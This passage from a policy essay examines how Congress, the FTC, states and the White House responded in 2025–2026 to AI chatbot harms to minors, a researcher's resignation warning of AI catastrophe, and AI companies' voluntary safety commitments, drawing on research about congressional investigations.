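By contrast, the FTC's orders were compulsory. The commission issued them under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Hawley's inquiry was almost four weeks old by then and may have prompted the orders, but the commission could also have been responding to the Reuters reporting or to the 44 attorneys general who had written to AI companies in late August. The FTC may even have influenced Hawley, since all five companies on his list had received its orders a week earlier.

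Character.AI's decision is the best candidate for congressional influence on a company. It came one day after senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company is unlikely to have planned such a large change overnight, but it may have known the bill was coming. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. It was also facing lawsuits from parents, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. Pressure from Congress was probably one of several reasons for the decision, and the lawsuits may well have mattered more.

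Meta announced new parental controls for its AI characters on 17 October, the day the documents Hawley had requested were due. In January 2026, shortly before a child-safety trial in New Mexico, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters altogether. The upcoming trial seems to explain the suspension at least as well as the Senate inquiry, which was by then five months old.

Congress has been slower to legislate. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act in April 2026. In June John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed another bill on chatbots and children (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). The House passed a broader package on children's online safety by a large majority on 29 June, but the Senate had different versions of some measures (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's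 Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Key senators thought the package did too little to hold companies accountable, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. In early August a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, some of which cover chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

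None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Congress also lagged behind the companies. Almost a year after Meta deleted its rule allowing chatbots to have romantic interactions with children, News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported in late July on another bill that would ban such interactions. The bill would still be worth passing, because Meta could restore its old rule at any time and other companies never promised to follow the new one.

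The states took up the subject faster. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone is a harder case, because Coxon did not need Congress to publicize it. The resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days (The News International, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026), a far larger audience than any hearing on AI has had.

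Dozens of members called for urgent action that week. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ted Lieu promoted the kill-switch bill he had introduced in July, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. His Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, was more cautious and called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". One senior House Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

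The leaders did much less. The House had only a few working days left before the election, and a group of its Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until it passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers instead. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to support a select committee. Many Democrats talked about AI as something to deal with in 2027.

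Senators were negotiating a more ambitious bill. By 14 September they had a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The News International credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind the bill. That seems too generous, because senators rarely agree on a bill like this in six days. The resignation more likely added some urgency to an existing negotiation.

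On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI safety board with enforceable standards. Warner requested unanimous consent, so a single senator could block the bill by objecting, and Ted Cruz objected. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He was working with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar on his own bill about catastrophic risks.

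Hawley cited Coxon's warning when he asked OpenAI for records, which was the one useful thing Congress added to it. The rest of Congress's response was mostly more people saying they were worried. A committee could have asked Anthropic's executives under oath whether they accepted their employees' estimates of the risk and what they had done about the risk. Their answers would have shown whether the company's leaders were telling investors, customers and staff the same thing, though not whether the estimates were right.

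Coxon did not testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September but was due to appear before the New York City Council five days later, alongside representatives of large AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked AI whistleblowers to testify on a package of local bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

### The White House commitments

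While Cruz was blocking Warner's bill, the heads of several AI companies were at the White House with Trump and Johnson. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each promised to control and monitor its models internally, have an outside auditor check those controls, and have a committee of its board review the results.

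Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce the agreement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text did allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

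It would be hard to show that Congress caused this agreement, because the companies had recently disclosed several security incidents, voters were anxious about AI, and the election was five weeks away. The possibility of stricter rules in 2027 may have contributed, since executives who expect regulation have a reason to look responsible beforehand. But Johnson stood outside the White House that day and did not commit to any legislation, which weakened the threat. He could also cite the companies' promises as a reason to wait.

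In December the companies made their promises more precise, agreeing to hire auditors, form safety-monitoring teams and publish plans for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire a respected auditor on time and show it very little.

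AI companies have made such promises before. In July 2023, seven of them accepted voluntary commitments on testing and security, which they intended to keep until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Congress has yet to replace these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that had made them, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little above 50 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. Some may have had good security that they did not describe, so the scores measure openness as much as safety.

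Congress can make the new commitments more useful by checking them. In February 2027 a committee chair could ask each company for its auditor's contract, the records the auditor has seen, and the date of the board meeting. An insider could tell staff whether the auditor had access to unreleased models. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to confirm that those commitments match what the companies tell Congress and regulators. This is good advice because a false public promise can become evidence in a consumer protection case even if it was voluntary.

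### What studies have found

Most research on congressional investigations concerns presidents. In *Committee Probes and Presidential Approval* (2014), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler examined more than 3,500 investigative hearings held between 1953 and 2006 alongside monthly approval ratings. They estimated that 20 additional days of hearings in a month lowered a president's approval by only about 2.5 percentage points. Scandals can cause both hearings and falling approval, so they also ran a survey experiment. People reacted more strongly to an accusation of presidential misconduct when it came from a congressional committee than when the same accusation had no congressional source.

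This result is encouraging for an insider because it suggests that a committee can add weight to a charge even when the facts do not change. But the experiment did not compare a committee with a named whistleblower who had given up a stake in a company, and Coxon might have been more convincing than most committees. Company executives' jobs also don't depend on approval ratings, and many people use ChatGPT without an opinion of OpenAI's management.

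Kenneth Lowande's *Politicization and Responsiveness in Executive Agencies* (2019) examined more than 24,000 letters and other requests that members of Congress sent to 13 agencies between 2007 and 2017. Agencies gave priority to policy requests from members of the majority party. This advantage shrank where presidents had placed more political appointees, who favored the president's party and made agencies less responsive overall. Being in the majority will therefore help Democrats who write to regulators about an AI disclosure in 2027, but Trump's appointees may reduce much of that advantage.

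*Defining Congressional Oversight and Measuring Its Effectiveness* (2018) judges an inquiry by its quality and by whether both parties trusted its findings, as well as by any change in policy. This is sensible, since a careful investigation can fail to produce a law for reasons the investigators cannot control. But Carl Levin and Elise Bean, his staff director at PSI, based this standard on their long experience there rather than on a statistical estimate, and former investigators have an obvious interest in a generous standard.

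Researchers have done much less work on companies. The most relevant study may be *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006), which looked at drug companies during the debate over President Clinton's health care plan in the early 1990s. Companies more vulnerable to price regulation were more likely to try to head it off, notably by settling on similar, smaller price increases. This is good evidence that fear of a law can change conduct even if the law doesn't pass. But AI companies may have less to fear than the drug companies did, because the current president has promised to veto bills, whereas Clinton wanted to regulate the drug industry.

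A 1997 study by Kimberly Key is less reassuring. It found signs that cable television companies used accounting choices to report lower profits while Congress was considering whether to regulate them again. The prospect of regulation gave the companies an incentive to look less prosperous. An AI company might similarly respond to a hearing by narrowing its definition of a security incident, which would reduce the number it reports without making its tests any safer. Congressional staff should ask for the definition along with the count.

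There seems to be no comparable study of how AI companies respond to congressional letters or hearings. Researchers could design one fairly easily by recording every safety policy the leading companies publish and comparing changes after a letter with changes at similar companies that did not receive one. The sample would be small, however, and members tend to write when a company is already under pressure from the press, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of the letter.

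### Objections to relying on attention

The most common complaint is that attention does not last. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, realizes how much it would cost to solve, and gradually loses interest. AI warnings look vulnerable to this cycle. A company that expects the public to move on within months can promise reforms and then carry them out slowly.

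Baumgartner and Jones offer a partial answer. They found that bursts of attention often leave behind new agencies, programs and committees, which continue working after the public has lost interest. This answer depends on Congress creating something while people still care. A select committee with a budget, unlike a press release, would outlast the reaction to Coxon's post. Even without a new committee, members can ask for documents and set dates on which a company must report back.

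Partisan use of a warning can also make people less likely to believe it. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found evidence that Republican voters became more skeptical of climate change in response to Democratic politicians' messages in the news. An AI insider who appears only beside Democrats could also make Republican voters more skeptical in 2027, particularly if the hearing turns into an argument about Trump.

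But an insider who refused to deal with either party would have no one in Congress to tell. It helps to approach one member from each party, such as Hawley and Blumenthal. Insiders should also keep their evidence separate from their preferred policy, because a Republican who opposes a pause on AI development can still accept that an alert was ignored on 5 July.

The most serious objection to such inquiries is that publicity can punish people who have broken no law. In 1954 a Senate subcommittee investigated whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency, and the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham testified that they contributed to it. Publishers adopted a strict code within months, and EC Comics soon abandoned its horror titles. In 2012 the historian Carol Tilley reported that Wertham had manipulated and exaggerated some of his evidence.

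Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, similarly warns against "moral panic" about chatbots and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms over blanket bans. This is a fair criticism of some bills, but it doesn't apply very well to the Meta case, where the company confirmed that the leaked rules were genuine.

The rule in *Watkins* against exposure for its own sake gives people named at a hearing some protection, so a chair who wants to publish OpenAI's emails should be able to explain what law they might inform. But courts seldom enforce the rule, so those people depend heavily on the committee's restraint. House rules let a committee hear testimony in private if it may defame, degrade or incriminate someone.

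Large companies need less protection than individuals do. OpenAI can answer an accusation the same day through its lawyers and press office, but an engineer named in a leaked email may have to stay silent to keep their job. Committees should give both a chance to respond before publication and should usually leave out junior employees' names. If a company resumed tests it had halted, for example, the public would have good reason to know which executive allowed it, but would seldom need the name of the engineer who restarted them.
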